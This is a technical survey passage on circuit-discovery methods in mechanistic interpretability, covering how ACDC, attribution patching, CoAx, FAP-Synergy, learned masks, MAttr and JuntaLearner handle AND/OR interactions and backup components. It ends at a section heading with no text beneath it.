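ACDC and edge attribution patching both miss edges in OR gates, but in different ways. ACDC tests edges one after another with noising. It removes the first edge of an OR gate because the output doesn't change, and then keeps the last one. It therefore finds one edge per gate, and which one depends on the search order. Edge attribution patching scores each edge with all the others in place, so it finds none.

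Chen, Yang and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer with two heads that each output 1 when active. If $x$ is the sum of the two outputs, the AND gate computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and the OR gate computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The OR gate's gradient is zero at $x = 2$, where both heads are active.

One remedy is to search using both noising and denoising. Edges found only by noising count as AND, edges found only by denoising count as OR, and edges found by both count as ADDER. For edge attribution patching, this means adding the scores from the clean and corrupted gradients, which takes one extra backward pass.

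The combined search was tested on indirect object identification and two other tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the circuits it found did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, especially with edge attribution patching. The combined search also made edge attribution patching's circuits more faithful, but it made little difference to the faithfulness of ACDC's circuits.

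The gates found on IOI fit the known circuit. AND gates mostly combine heads with different roles, such as the previous token and duplicate token heads that feed an induction head. OR gates mostly combine heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

The labels are uncertain because they depend on the two searches returning circuits of comparable size. If the denoising circuit is too small, many ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabeled as AND. The researchers assume that equal sizes work best, based on a test with a 100-edge IOI circuit. Real interactions also vary in degree, and some don't fit any of the three gates. For example, the negative name movers do about half as much harm when S-inhibition head 8.6 is corrupted.

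### Finding backups by removing what they back up

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (CoAx for short) looks for components that start to matter only after others fail. The researcher supplies a set $S$ of primary components, such as the three name movers, and CoAx tests every other component $u$:

1. Remove $u$ from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove $S$, then remove $u$ as well, and measure how much the output changes because of $u$.
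3. Subtract the first change from the second.

With $z$ for the logits of the intact model and a subscript for whatever is missing,

$$\text{score}(u) = E(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - E(z - z_u)$$

$E$ is the variance of the logit changes over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that shifts every logit equally therefore counts as zero. Even an important component scores zero if it matters equally with and without $S$.

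The method comes with a proof that measurements on the intact model can't reveal some backups. Suppose the output is $q + (1 - q)\,b$, where $q$ is 1 if the primary components work and 0 if they don't, and $b$ is the activation of a backup. When $q = 1$, the gradient of the output with respect to $b$ is zero, and removing the backup doesn't change the output. A useless component with the same activation would give the same measurements, so no score based on them can distinguish the two. Denoising can sometimes distinguish them, if the corrupted prompt happens to disable the primary components.

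A second result is that the change in $u$'s effect after removing $S$ equals the sum of all the interaction terms in the decomposition of joint effects that contain $u$ and at least one member of $S$. When $S$ consists of three name movers, there are seven such terms per candidate. CoAx measures only their total, but on each prompt it needs only two runs per candidate plus two shared by all candidates, regardless of the size of $S$.

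On IOI in GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and measured how often one of the eight known backups ranked above a head that wasn't a backup. CoAx scored 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best score using only the intact model was 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers were removed, without CoAx's subtraction, scored 0.758. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, CoAx found the backups no better than chance (0.40).

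The study then added CoAx's top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. The test compares how much removing the name movers hurts the circuit with how much it hurts the full model. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the circuit found by hand. Selecting heads without the subtraction reduced the gap further, to 0.18, but removing those heads changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about three times as much.

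The evidence beyond the known backups is weaker. CoAx's scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

Studies also partly disagree about the backups themselves. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that three of the four backups that resemble name movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are corrupted. But corrupting the name movers raises the effect of 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 goes from hurting performance by 0.36 to helping by 0.24. The results may differ because CoAx's main test replaces heads with zeros and measures changes across the whole vocabulary, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues use corrupted values and compare only the two names.

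Applying CoAx to features would require choosing $S$, and the features already in the circuit would be a natural choice. Exact scoring would take more than 8,000 runs for an average IOI prompt in Llama-3.2-1B. Comparing gradient-based scores with and without $S$ would be far more practical, and it did almost as well on the heads (0.938).

### What carries over to features

The formulas apply to any component, but most of the measurements here are for attention heads. Interactions can make up as large a share of a feature's score as of a head's. A feature changes the activation less than a whole head does, so its interaction term is smaller, but its noising and denoising effects shrink roughly in proportion.

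The most direct evidence on features comes from Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. On each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token position, and recorded the output after removing each of 384 random subsets. They used 256 of the results to fit a model that adds up a fixed effect for each feature, then tested it on the other 128. They did this for six tasks, including IOI, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B.

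Simple addition worked well, with predictions that had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the real outputs. Adding a term for each pair of features raised this to 0.996 and improved the ranking in all 18 combinations of model and task, so the interactions were small but consistent. One version of FAP relies on such pairwise effects to rerank features near the cutoff.

Addition works well partly because of the learned features. Ma and colleagues repeated the test with random rotations of the same 16 directions, which span the same space but don't match the learned features. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, addition left a median of 2% of the variance unexplained with the learned features and 12% with the rotated ones. A single AND or OR gate with two inputs would leave a third unexplained.

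These results support single-feature scores less than they appear to. Each fitted effect is an average over many combinations of the other features, while a noising score measures the effect in just one combination. An additive model fitted to an OR gate gives each feature an effect of 0.5, but noising gives each a score of zero. The additive model also did much worse when the researchers combined features to steer a language model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Its rank correlation was 0.587, and adding pairwise terms raised it to 0.779. All 16 features are at the same layer and position, so the test can't measure interactions between features in different layers, which is where the dependencies and backups among heads occur.

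## Reranking features near the cutoff by their pairwise effects

FAP-Synergy is a variant of Feature Attribution Patching (FAP) that uses pairwise effects to choose the last features in a circuit. Chen and colleagues designed it because a feature just below the cutoff may be weak alone but matter a great deal alongside features already in the circuit. An average prompt has millions of possible feature pairs, so they test only features near the cutoff, each with a few partners.

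### From pairwise tests to a new ranking

The method starts from an ordinary FAP ranking and a budget of $K$ places:

1. Put the highest-scoring features in a core, whose places are secure, and the features around the cutoff in a boundary group.
2. For each boundary feature, sample eight partners from the core.
3. For each partner, measure how much of the metric comes back when both features are restored, and subtract what each restores alone.
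4. Take the median of the eight results, normalise it and replace negative values with zero.
5. Multiply by 3 and add the result to the feature's FAP score.
6. Sort the boundary group by the new scores and fill the places that the core leaves open.

With $R$ for the recovery, $b$ for the boundary feature and $c$ for a core partner,

$$\mathrm{Syn}(b,c) = R(b,c) - R(b) - R(c)$$

$$S'_b = S_b + 3\,\max\{0,\ \mathrm{norm}(\operatorname{median}_c\,\mathrm{Syn}(b,c))\}$$

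Suppose a feature has a FAP score of 0.30, and the last feature to make the cutoff has 0.34. Restoring the first feature alone recovers 0.02 of the logit difference. Restoring one core partner alone recovers 0.10, and restoring both recovers 0.18, so their synergy is $0.18 - 0.02 - 0.10 = 0.06$. Suppose the feature's synergies with its eight partners are −0.05, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.09, which have a median of 0.02. If normalising turns this into 0.05, the new score is $0.30 + 3 \times 0.05 = 0.45$. The feature then replaces the one that scored 0.34, unless that one also gets a bonus. If the median had been −0.02, the score would have stayed at 0.30.

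The median keeps one unusual partner from determining the bonus, but it also excludes features that depend on a single partner. If a feature works only with one particular core feature, its synergy with the other seven partners is close to zero, and so is the median. A feature gets a bonus only if it has positive synergy with about half of its sampled partners.

### Which interactions earn a bonus

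Synergy is positive for AND interactions and negative for OR interactions. The pairwise term for noising has the opposite signs.

There is good evidence that some components cooperate on the IOI task. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues paired each of GPT-2 small's four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that send them information about the repeated name. In all 36 pairs, each head had less effect once the other was corrupted, which is the AND pattern. The pairwise terms ranged from −0.004 to −0.503.

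First-order rankings can also lose such components. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that attribution patching drops the S-inhibition heads when used to produce a very small IOI circuit. The framework preserved these heads by using attribution patching only to find a promising part of the model, then applying edge pruning, which learns which edges to keep by optimising them together.

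FAP-Synergy's bonus may not go to the features that FAP misses. Chen and colleagues describe the FAP score as an estimate of how much a feature helps restore the clean behaviour from the corrupted state. Gradients from the corrupted run miss pure AND pairs, so neither feature would reach the boundary group, and the bonus could help one only if its partners already scored highly for some other reason. Gradients from the clean run instead miss redundant features, which get no bonus because their synergy is negative.

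### Gains by budget

The table shows the KL divergence at the last token before and after reranking, where lower is better. The final column gives the result of exact single-feature patching with 50 features.

| Task and model | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 | Exact patching, K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 → 1.22 | 1.13 → 1.12 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 1.26 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.81 |
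| Python documentation, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Python documentation, Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 → 0.40 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.40 |

With 50 features, reranking lowers the KL divergence by 8% to 10% on IOI and by 2% to 5% on the documentation task. With 100 features, it lowers the divergence by 0.01 or less, and with 400 or 800, the divergence is the same to two decimal places. Chen and colleagues explain that competition for the last places is strongest when few features are allowed, and that the ranking stabilises as the limit rises. They recommend plain FAP or CLT-RelP for circuits of more than 500 features.

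Faithfulness on IOI in Llama follows the same pattern. It rises from 0.27 to 0.30 with 50 features and from 0.34 to 0.35 with 100, and doesn't change with larger budgets.

Chen and colleagues write that FAP-Synergy clearly dominates at budgets of up to 100. It does beat plain FAP at $K = 50$ in every setting, but in Gemma, exact patching is slightly better on IOI (0.81 against 0.82) and ties on the documentation task. FAP-Synergy beats exact patching on both tasks in Llama and needs far less computation.

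The strong results of exact patching at $K = 50$ raise the possibility that part of FAP-Synergy's gain comes from measuring individual effects exactly. FAP-Synergy has to measure these effects for every boundary feature in order to subtract them. Reranking the boundary group by individual effects alone, without any pairs, might capture some of the same improvement. The published comparisons don't separate this contribution from that of the pairwise effects.

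The selected features are also somewhat easier to describe at $K = 50$. On IOI in Llama, reranking raises average clarity from 0.742 to 0.770, purity from 0.573 to 0.622 and responsiveness from 0.639 to 0.682. The same scores also rise in Gemma, but by less. At $K = 100$, the two methods' scores are practically identical. In Llama, the share of features with both purity and responsiveness below 0.5 is 37.98% for FAP and 37.95% for FAP-Synergy, so they probably select almost the same features.

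Chen and colleagues argue that the method's real advantage is efficiency, which they measure by relating description quality to the damage pruning does to the output. On their main efficiency measure, FAP-Synergy improves on FAP by about 0.1% in Llama and 0.04% in Gemma.

Another variant, FAP-Signal, reserves places for both positively and negatively scored features. It was meant to balance the circuit by keeping features that lower the correct answer's logit. It did no better than plain FAP, perhaps because ranking by absolute value already keeps features of both signs.

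### Are the gains larger than the noise?

Results vary between prompts by much more than reranking improves them. On IOI in Llama with 50 features, the standard deviation of the KL divergence is 0.60 for FAP and 0.56 for FAP-Synergy, while the gain is 0.11. But these standard deviations measure the spread across individual prompts, and an average over 2,000 prompts is much more certain than a single result.

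If the two sets of results were independent, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60^2 + 0.56^2}{2000}} \approx 0.018$$

The gain of 0.11 is about six times its standard error, and the ratio for Gemma is similar. The true uncertainty could be larger, because the IOI prompts come from a few templates and aren't fully independent. Still, the gains at $K = 50$ are unlikely to be due to chance. At $K = 100$, the gain of 0.01 in Llama is smaller than its standard error of about 0.017.

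A paired comparison would be more conclusive. Both methods run on the same prompts, so one can subtract their results on each prompt and look at the spread of the differences. This removes the variation caused by some prompts being harder for both methods. Chen and colleagues don't report such a comparison. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates or stability analyses for the circuits they find.

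Small gains in faithfulness need extra caution because the score is divided by the full model's effect, which can produce extreme values when that effect is near zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that this usually causes the worst scores.

For one subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to around 80 with a larger circuit. Finding a separate circuit for each prompt didn't remove these swings. Such swings may help explain why, at $K = 50$, FAP's faithfulness on IOI varies more than twice as much between prompts in Gemma as in Llama. A few extreme prompts can shift average faithfulness by more than reranking does. KL divergence doesn't involve the division used to compute faithfulness, so it is the safer measure for differences this small.

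### The tuning sweep

Chen and colleagues chose the weight of 3 and the size of the boundary group by testing 30 combinations on 500 separate IOI prompts with $K = 100$. Plain FAP had a KL divergence of 1.1399. The best combination, a weight of 3 and a boundary setting of 25%, lowered it by 0.0011, or about 0.1%.

They consider even improvements of less than 1% meaningful if consistent over many prompts. All 30 combinations improved on plain FAP, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all used the same prompts and mostly the same features. The results also don't vary smoothly with the size of the boundary group. The table shows the reduction in KL divergence, in thousandths, at a weight of 3.

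| Boundary setting | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction (thousandths) | 0.04 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that widening the boundary group beyond 25% adds features that are less relevant and dilutes the useful pairs. But the reduction almost disappears at 20% and grows again between 30% and 40%, so the peak at 25% may be partly noise. The weight hardly matters, since raising it from 3 to 4 at the best boundary setting changes the result by only 0.00002.

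The sweep also helps interpret the main result for $K = 100$, where rounding could make a true gain of 0.001 appear as a drop from 1.13 to 1.12.

The gain at $K = 50$ is about a hundred times larger than the best gain in the sweep. Choosing the best of 30 settings can't explain it, since the tuning used a different budget and different prompts. However, the stabilising ranking that Chen and colleagues describe doesn't obviously explain why doubling the budget removes nearly all of the benefit. Repeating the sweep at $K = 50$ would show whether the large gain is stable across settings.

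### Fifty features instead of seventy-five

Chen and colleagues compare the gain from reranking with that from a larger budget. On IOI, FAP-Synergy with 50 features has a KL divergence of 1.22 in Llama and 0.82 in Gemma, about the same as plain FAP's 1.22 and 0.81 with 75 features. They conclude that reranking can reduce the interpretation budget by about 33%. The faithfulness results for Llama fit this claim, since the reranked circuit scores 0.30, about halfway between plain FAP's 0.27 with 50 features and 0.34 with 100.

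The 33% applies to the number of features someone has to interpret on each prompt. The saving in money is modest, since describing 25 fewer features saves about 59 cents on a single prompt. If the number of unique features fell in proportion, the saving over all 2,000 IOI prompts in Llama would be less than a third of the 103 dollars that the descriptions cost at $K = 100$.

The saving also doesn't account for the additional forward passes. Each boundary feature must be measured once alone and eight times jointly with sampled partners. The partners must also be measured alone, although boundary features can share those measurements. Chen and colleagues report the same running time for both methods at budgets of up to 200, so the extra work is apparently small at those budgets. At $K = 800$, reranking doubles the running time to about 48 hours and produces no measurable gain. The best argument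 for reranking is therefore that it saves human readers time, since they would have a third fewer features to understand.

### The "J-initial" feature

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a feature in layer 0 of Llama that responds to words beginning with J, such as "Java" and "Jacob". Its FAP score was just below the cutoff, and the synergy bonus brought it into the circuit.

One of its partners is a layer 5 feature for given names, with a synergy of about +0.156. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model uses the initial letter as early evidence that "Jacob" is a name, which strengthens the name feature. On their account, removing the J feature makes the name feature less reliable for names like this one.

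The strongest interaction reported for the J feature is negative. Its synergy with a different layer 0 feature, which responds specifically to "Jacob", is about −0.375, more than twice the size of the positive example. The paper gives two possible explanations. The "Jacob" feature may be an overfitted backup that the CLT learned while reconstructing the model's activations, or a shortcut that suppresses the J feature's contribution.

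The example shows that the bonus can change a circuit, but it is weak evidence that the change is an improvement. The positive synergy means that the two features restore more together than separately, but it doesn't establish that one acts through the other. Testing that would require changing the J feature and measuring the name feature's activation. The large negative synergy also suggests that the "Jacob" feature already provides much of what the J feature contributes on "Jacob", so another feature might have been a better choice for the circuit.

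Chen and colleagues argue that their evaluation underrates FAP-Synergy because it describes and grades features one at a time, while the method is meant to preserve combinations. This is a reasonable objection to the description scores, but it doesn't apply to the KL divergence. They measure KL divergence with all the selected features in place, so it should already reflect any benefit from preserving combinations.

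### Redundant features and larger groups

Because FAP-Synergy replaces negative synergy with zero, it never lowers a feature's score for being redundant. Two interchangeable features with high FAP scores can both stay in the core, which the method doesn't re-examine. A redundant feature in the boundary group loses its place only if a synergy bonus moves another feature above it. When the budget is tight, lowering the scores of redundant features could help produce a faithful circuit as much as raising the scores of synergistic ones, since each duplicate removed makes room for another feature.

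Like other pairwise scores, synergy misses effects that need three or more features, so a feature that helps only alongside two others gets no bonus. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured a strong group effect in the IOI circuit. The negative name mover head 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 once all three name movers are corrupted. Testing the head with one name mover at a time could miss this reversal.

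Evidence on groups of features is scarce and comes from outside language models. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features from a model trained on data about individual cells. Removing two features together had, on average, 74% of the sum of their separate effects. For three features from the same biological pathway, the figure was 59%. If all three had equal effects, individual and pairwise effects alone would predict 48%, which would noticeably underestimate the group's effect.

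The study interprets these results as redundancy and concludes that the model has no gates that require several features at once. Its removal tests don't support the second conclusion, because an AND gate also makes the joint effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects. Restoring features instead of removing them, as FAP-Synergy does, would distinguish an AND gate from two features that can replace each other.

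A more direct test for a fixed budget would be to restore the whole core, add one boundary feature and measure how much more of the behaviour comes back. This needs one additional run per boundary feature instead of eight joint runs. The result would include the feature's interactions with groups of core features as well as with single ones, and a feature that duplicates something in the core would get a low score.

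## Learning a ranking from sets of components

Researchers can train a mask over all components together instead of scoring them one at a time. The mask gives each component a weight between 0 and 1. A component with weight 1 computes as usual, and one with weight 0 takes a replacement value, such as its value on the corrupted prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, so a component gets a high weight if it is useful alongside the others that remain. The weights can therefore reflect interactions between components.

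### A binary mask in Gemma 9B

A 2025 forum post, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, applied this idea to SAE features in a model with about nine billion parameters. The researchers used only four SAEs, all on the residual stream and roughly ten layers apart. At each position of a prompt template, the mask keeps some features and replaces the others with their average values at that position. Training pushes the circuit's logit difference towards the full model's and penalises the number of features kept. The mask's weights can be fractional early in training but gradually settle at 0 or 1.

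The researchers left out the SAEs' error terms because these can make a bad SAE look good. A worse SAE leaves more information in its error term, which counts as a single node, so the circuit needs fewer nodes to reach a given faithfulness. Without error terms, everything that later layers receive at those four points has to pass through the features.

The mask recovered more of the logit difference with fewer features than a ranking by integrated gradients on all four tasks tested, which were IOI, subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, and two tasks about predicting the output of Python code. The two methods were fairly close on agreement, but on a task about looking up a key in a Python dictionary, integrated gradients never recovered more than half of the performance. The main result is a circuit with fewer than 20 features and 95% faithfulness.

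The researchers think that ranking features separately can keep an early feature but drop the later ones that pass on its information. They demonstrated this failure only in a toy example.

Optimising a mask might select features that can perform the task even though the model doesn't normally use them. To test for this, the researchers also removed the circuits from the full model. Performance fell close to zero for both methods, and in some cases removing the circuit found by integrated gradients lowered it slightly more. The mask was better at preserving the behaviour with few features, but no better at finding features whose removal destroys it.

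The researchers also used the dictionary circuit to correctly predict a mistake by the model. When code looks up a key in a dictionary, the model should output the key's value if the key exists and "Traceback", the start of Python's error message, if it doesn't. The circuit relied on features that respond to any repeated token, so the researchers wrote a dictionary in which the requested name appeared as a value instead of a key. The model gave the right answer, "Traceback", a probability of only 8% and gave the digit "1" 66%.

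Readers of the post raised several objections:

- The method returns a set of features at each of four layers, with no edges between them. It doesn't show where or how the model computed anything. One commenter pointed out that an SAE on the last layer alone could recover the behaviour almost perfectly and explain almost nothing.
- The post has no comparison between four widely spaced SAEs and SAEs at every layer.
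- Learned masks weren't new. An earlier method, edge pruning, had used them to find circuits, and a similar mask over larger components had done about as well as ACDC in the original ACDC study. The researchers replied that their units and metrics were different.
- A penalty on the number of features tends to keep one representative of a strongly interacting group. It can also miss the group entirely if its members matter only in combination.

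The last objection is only partly a drawback, because leaving out duplicates leaves room for other components in a small circuit. Missing a group of components that work only together is a failure, however, and training on sets should prevent it.

### Why 20 features and 50 features aren't comparable

Fewer than 20 features for 95% faithfulness looks far better than the results for CLT features, where Chen and colleagues stayed below 0.3 on IOI with 50. But the two experiments differ in almost every respect:

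| | Mask in Gemma 9B | FAP with K = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | SAEs on the residual stream at four layers | CLT features, which replace the MLP layers |
| Selection | One set for the whole task | A new set for each prompt |
| Method | Trained to reproduce the logit difference | Ranked by gradient-based scores |
| IOI | Needed many more features than the headline figure | 0.27 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.29 in Gemma-2-2B |

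The location of the features probably matters most. The residual stream contains the results of all earlier layers, so a single feature for "the subject is plural" can represent everything the model did to work that out. A CLT feature represents only part of what the MLP layers add. Four SAEs also provide features at only four places in the model, while a CLT has features at every layer.

Other differences favour the CLT experiment. It chose a new set for each prompt, which is easier than finding one set that works for all of them, and it had error terms, which the mask did not.

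IOI was the hardest task for the mask because a name can reach the output only if every SAE along the way keeps a feature for it. Prompts with many different names therefore require a circuit with many features for individual names. The researchers included IOI as a stress test for this reason, and the mask still did better on it than integrated gradients.

### One ranking for every size

A mask trained with a fixed penalty gives a circuit of one size. To get other sizes, researchers have to train again with different penalties. Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), by Arora and colleagues, learns a single ranking for all sizes by changing the permitted size at every training step:

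1. Give every component a score of 0.
2. Pick a random number $k$ between 1 and one less than the number of components, and a random prompt pair.
3. Turn the scores into mask weights that add up to $k$.
4. Run the model with each component partly patched according to its weight.
5. Use the gradient of the logit difference to update all the scores, and repeat from step 2.

With $s_i$ for the score of component $i$ and $\alpha_i$ for its weight, the mask and the partial patch are

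$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

$$\text{value used} = \alpha_i \times \text{current value} + (1 - \alpha_i) \times \text{corrupted value}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The algorithm sets the shift $c_k$, which is the same for all components, so that the weights have the right sum.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For $k = 1$, the shift is about −1.1 and the weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. For $k = 2$, the shift is about +1.1 and the weights are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with $k$ and the order never changes, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. Components are partially patched only during training. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues keep the top $k$ components intact and fully patch the rest.

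Forcing the circuits to be nested probably does little harm. When Arora and colleagues trained two older mask methods separately for different sizes, an average of 97% of the components in a smaller circuit also appeared in the larger one for one method, and 90% for the other. The Gemma 9B masks were also nearly nested. Training the older methods at many sizes took about 50 times as much computation as MAttr and gave worse results.

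### What the first training step computes

The gradient for a component's score has a familiar form:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i(1 - \alpha_i)\,(g_i - \bar{g})$$

Here $g_i$ is the attribution patching score of component $i$, computed in the partly patched run, and $\bar{g}$ is a weighted average over all components. The factor $\alpha_i(1 - \alpha_i)$ is largest when the weight $\alpha_i$ is near 0.5, so training concentrates on components close to the current cutoff.

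At the first step, all the scores are 0, so every component has the same weight $t = k/N$, where $N$ is the number of components. Averaging the gradient over all possible values of $k$ gives

$$\text{expected score} \propto \int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,\big(g_i(t) - \bar{g}(t)\big)\,dt$$

This is integrated gradients along a path on which all components change together from corrupted to clean, with two differences. The factor $6t(1-t)$ gives the middle of the path the most weight, and subtracting the average shifts all the scores equally, which doesn't change the order of the components. A single step of ordinary gradient descent therefore ranks components, on average, by a weighted form of integrated gradients, with an error that shrinks as the number of components grows.

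How $k$ is chosen determines the weighting. If $k$ is uniform on a logarithmic scale, small values are more common and the factor becomes $2(1-t)$. This gives the most weight to the corrupted end of the path, which is the end that matters for small circuits.

From the second step on, each component's gradient depends on the others' scores. In the OR example, either of two features can produce the output, and the gradient for each is one minus the other's weight. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the gradients are also 0.6 and 0.4. The first feature therefore gains more, and the gap widens until the second is far down the ranking. In the AND example, each gradient equals the other feature's weight, so the second feature has the larger gradient and catches up. Training thus tends to separate redundant features and keep cooperating features together, which is what a small faithful circuit requires.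 Integrated gradients gives the two features equal scores in both cases.

A real example is head 9.6, a name mover for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, which looks harmful under noising because other heads compensate for it. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, exact patching and integrated gradients both rank it among the lowest heads, while MAttr ranks it highly. Other mask methods also keep it, and so does one method that only changes the rules of backpropagation, so recovering this head doesn't require a trained mask.

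### A leaderboard score of 5.6

MAttr's ranking of edges leads the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It beats the runner-up on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%. Circuits that exactly matched the full model's performance would score 1, so most of the 5.6 must come from circuits exceeding that performance.

MAttr overshoots the model's logit difference because its objective is to maximise the difference rather than match the model's. It therefore puts components that lower the correct answer's logit at the bottom of the ranking. Arora and colleagues tested other objectives on heads and MLP layers over ten tasks. Training on the logit difference gave an average CPR of 1.67, while training on the KL divergence from the full model gave 0.98. Compactness, which rewards small circuits that give the right answer, was 0.52 in both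 cases, so the extra logit difference did not help small circuits choose correctly.

The rankings of edges for IOI in GPT-2 small show a similar split on MIB's validation prompts:

| Ranking of edges | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 2.02 | 0.90 |
| MAttr, all sizes equally likely | 10.59 | 0.74 |
| MAttr, small sizes more likely | 10.19 | 0.96 |

The default version has five times the CPR of EAP-IG but does worse with small circuits. Choosing small sizes more often during training fixes this and barely lowers CPR, so that version is more relevant for someone who wants 50 features.

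### SAE features in Llama

Arora and colleagues also ranked SAE features of the MLP outputs in Llama-3.1 8B on four subject-verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks. They did not test these features on IOI. The table shows averages over the eight tasks. The last row shows results for a version of MAttr with learning switched off, which should behave much like integrated gradients.

| Ranking of SAE features | CPR | Compactness |
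|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| MAttr, all sizes equally likely | 5.83 | 0.47 |
| MAttr, small sizes more likely | 3.73 | 0.58 |
| MAttr without learning | 1.19 | 0.57 |

MAttr has a large lead in CPR but almost none in compactness. Its default version falls well behind integrated gradients there, and the version that favours small sizes is ahead by only 0.01. Most of the improvement in compactness over attribution patching comes from averaging gradients along a path, and learning adds very little.

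Attribution patching gives a weak result here even though first-order scores for single SAE features can agree almost perfectly with exact patching. That agreement is for changing one feature in an otherwise clean run. Testing a small circuit means patching nearly everything outside it, and gradients from the clean run are a poor guide to how a feature behaves under those conditions.

Training on features is also sensitive to the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice, divides each update by the recent size of that component's gradients, plus a small constant $\epsilon$. With the default $\epsilon$, the first step depends only on whether a component is better or worse than average, not by how much. This hurt the rankings of neurons and features, but not those of heads and edges. On arithmetic tasks where earlier work had identified important neurons, MAttr with the default $\epsilon$ found them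 no better than chance. Raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ largely solved the problem. Anyone applying the method to another kind of dictionary would probably have to check $\epsilon$ again.

### JuntaLearner

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues designed JuntaLearner to find sets of components whose removal does the most damage. Each component has a number, its inclusion logit, that determines how often it appears in the sampled sets. Training works as follows:

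1. Add random noise to every inclusion logit and take the $k$ components with the highest results as a set. Repeat this to get several sets.
2. Patch each set with its corrupted values in the clean run and measure how much the logit difference falls.
3. Raise the inclusion logits of components that make the sets more damaging, and lower those of the others.
4. Reduce $k$ once the leading components stop changing or the stage runs out of steps.

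The choice of a set is discrete and has no useful gradient, so the method patches complete sets in the forward pass and takes the gradient from a smooth approximation of the choice.

The default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads fail together. In the OR example, a set has an effect only if it contains both features, and its score then counts in favour of both. Smaller sets help separate the heads that matter from those that merely appeared in sets with them.

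The final ranking orders components by the sum of their gradients recorded during training. It doesn't use the inclusion logits, because Adam's normalisation removes most of the information about the size of each effect. Each training step gets equal weight, and no step can add more than three times a component's typical gradient. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the equal weighting and the cap as engineering choices with no basis in the theory.

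### Holding backups still

Sampling sets reveals a backup only if the set contains both the backup and the component it replaces. The other approach is to stop the backup from reacting. JuntaLearner can hold some components downstream of the patched set at their clean values. These components are the witnesses, a term from the philosophy of causation. With $M$ for the patched set and $W$ for the witnesses,

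$$\text{effect} = \mathrm{LD}(\text{clean}) - \mathrm{LD}(\text{clean},\ M \leftarrow \text{corrupted},\ W \leftarrow \text{clean})$$

Suppose one head copies the name and raises the logit difference by 3, while a later head stays inactive unless the first one fails. Patching the first head alone has no effect, because the later head takes over. If the later head is held at its clean, inactive value as a witness, the logit difference falls by 3 and the first head is credited with the full effect. A witness doesn't help if both heads are already active on the clean prompt, because the second head keeps working when held at its clean value. In that case, only patching both heads would reveal their importance.

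Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues used this method to rank the name movers above their backups again on IOI in GPT-2 small. With witnesses, the noising effect of the name movers rose from 0.14 to 1.16, while that of the backups fell from 0.74 to 0.60.

The 0.74 seems to contradict Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, who reported that backup name movers have low noising effects. The results probably differ because the 0.74 is for a group of heads and the low effects are for single heads. The caption of the figure with the 0.74 refers to the name mover group, although the text doesn't state outright that the scores are for whole groups. Eight heads with small separate effects could still have a large effect together. The corrupted prompts also differ. The group result comes from prompts that replace only the second mention of the subject with a third name, while the single-head result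 comes from prompts with three unrelated names.

### Results on fifteen combinations

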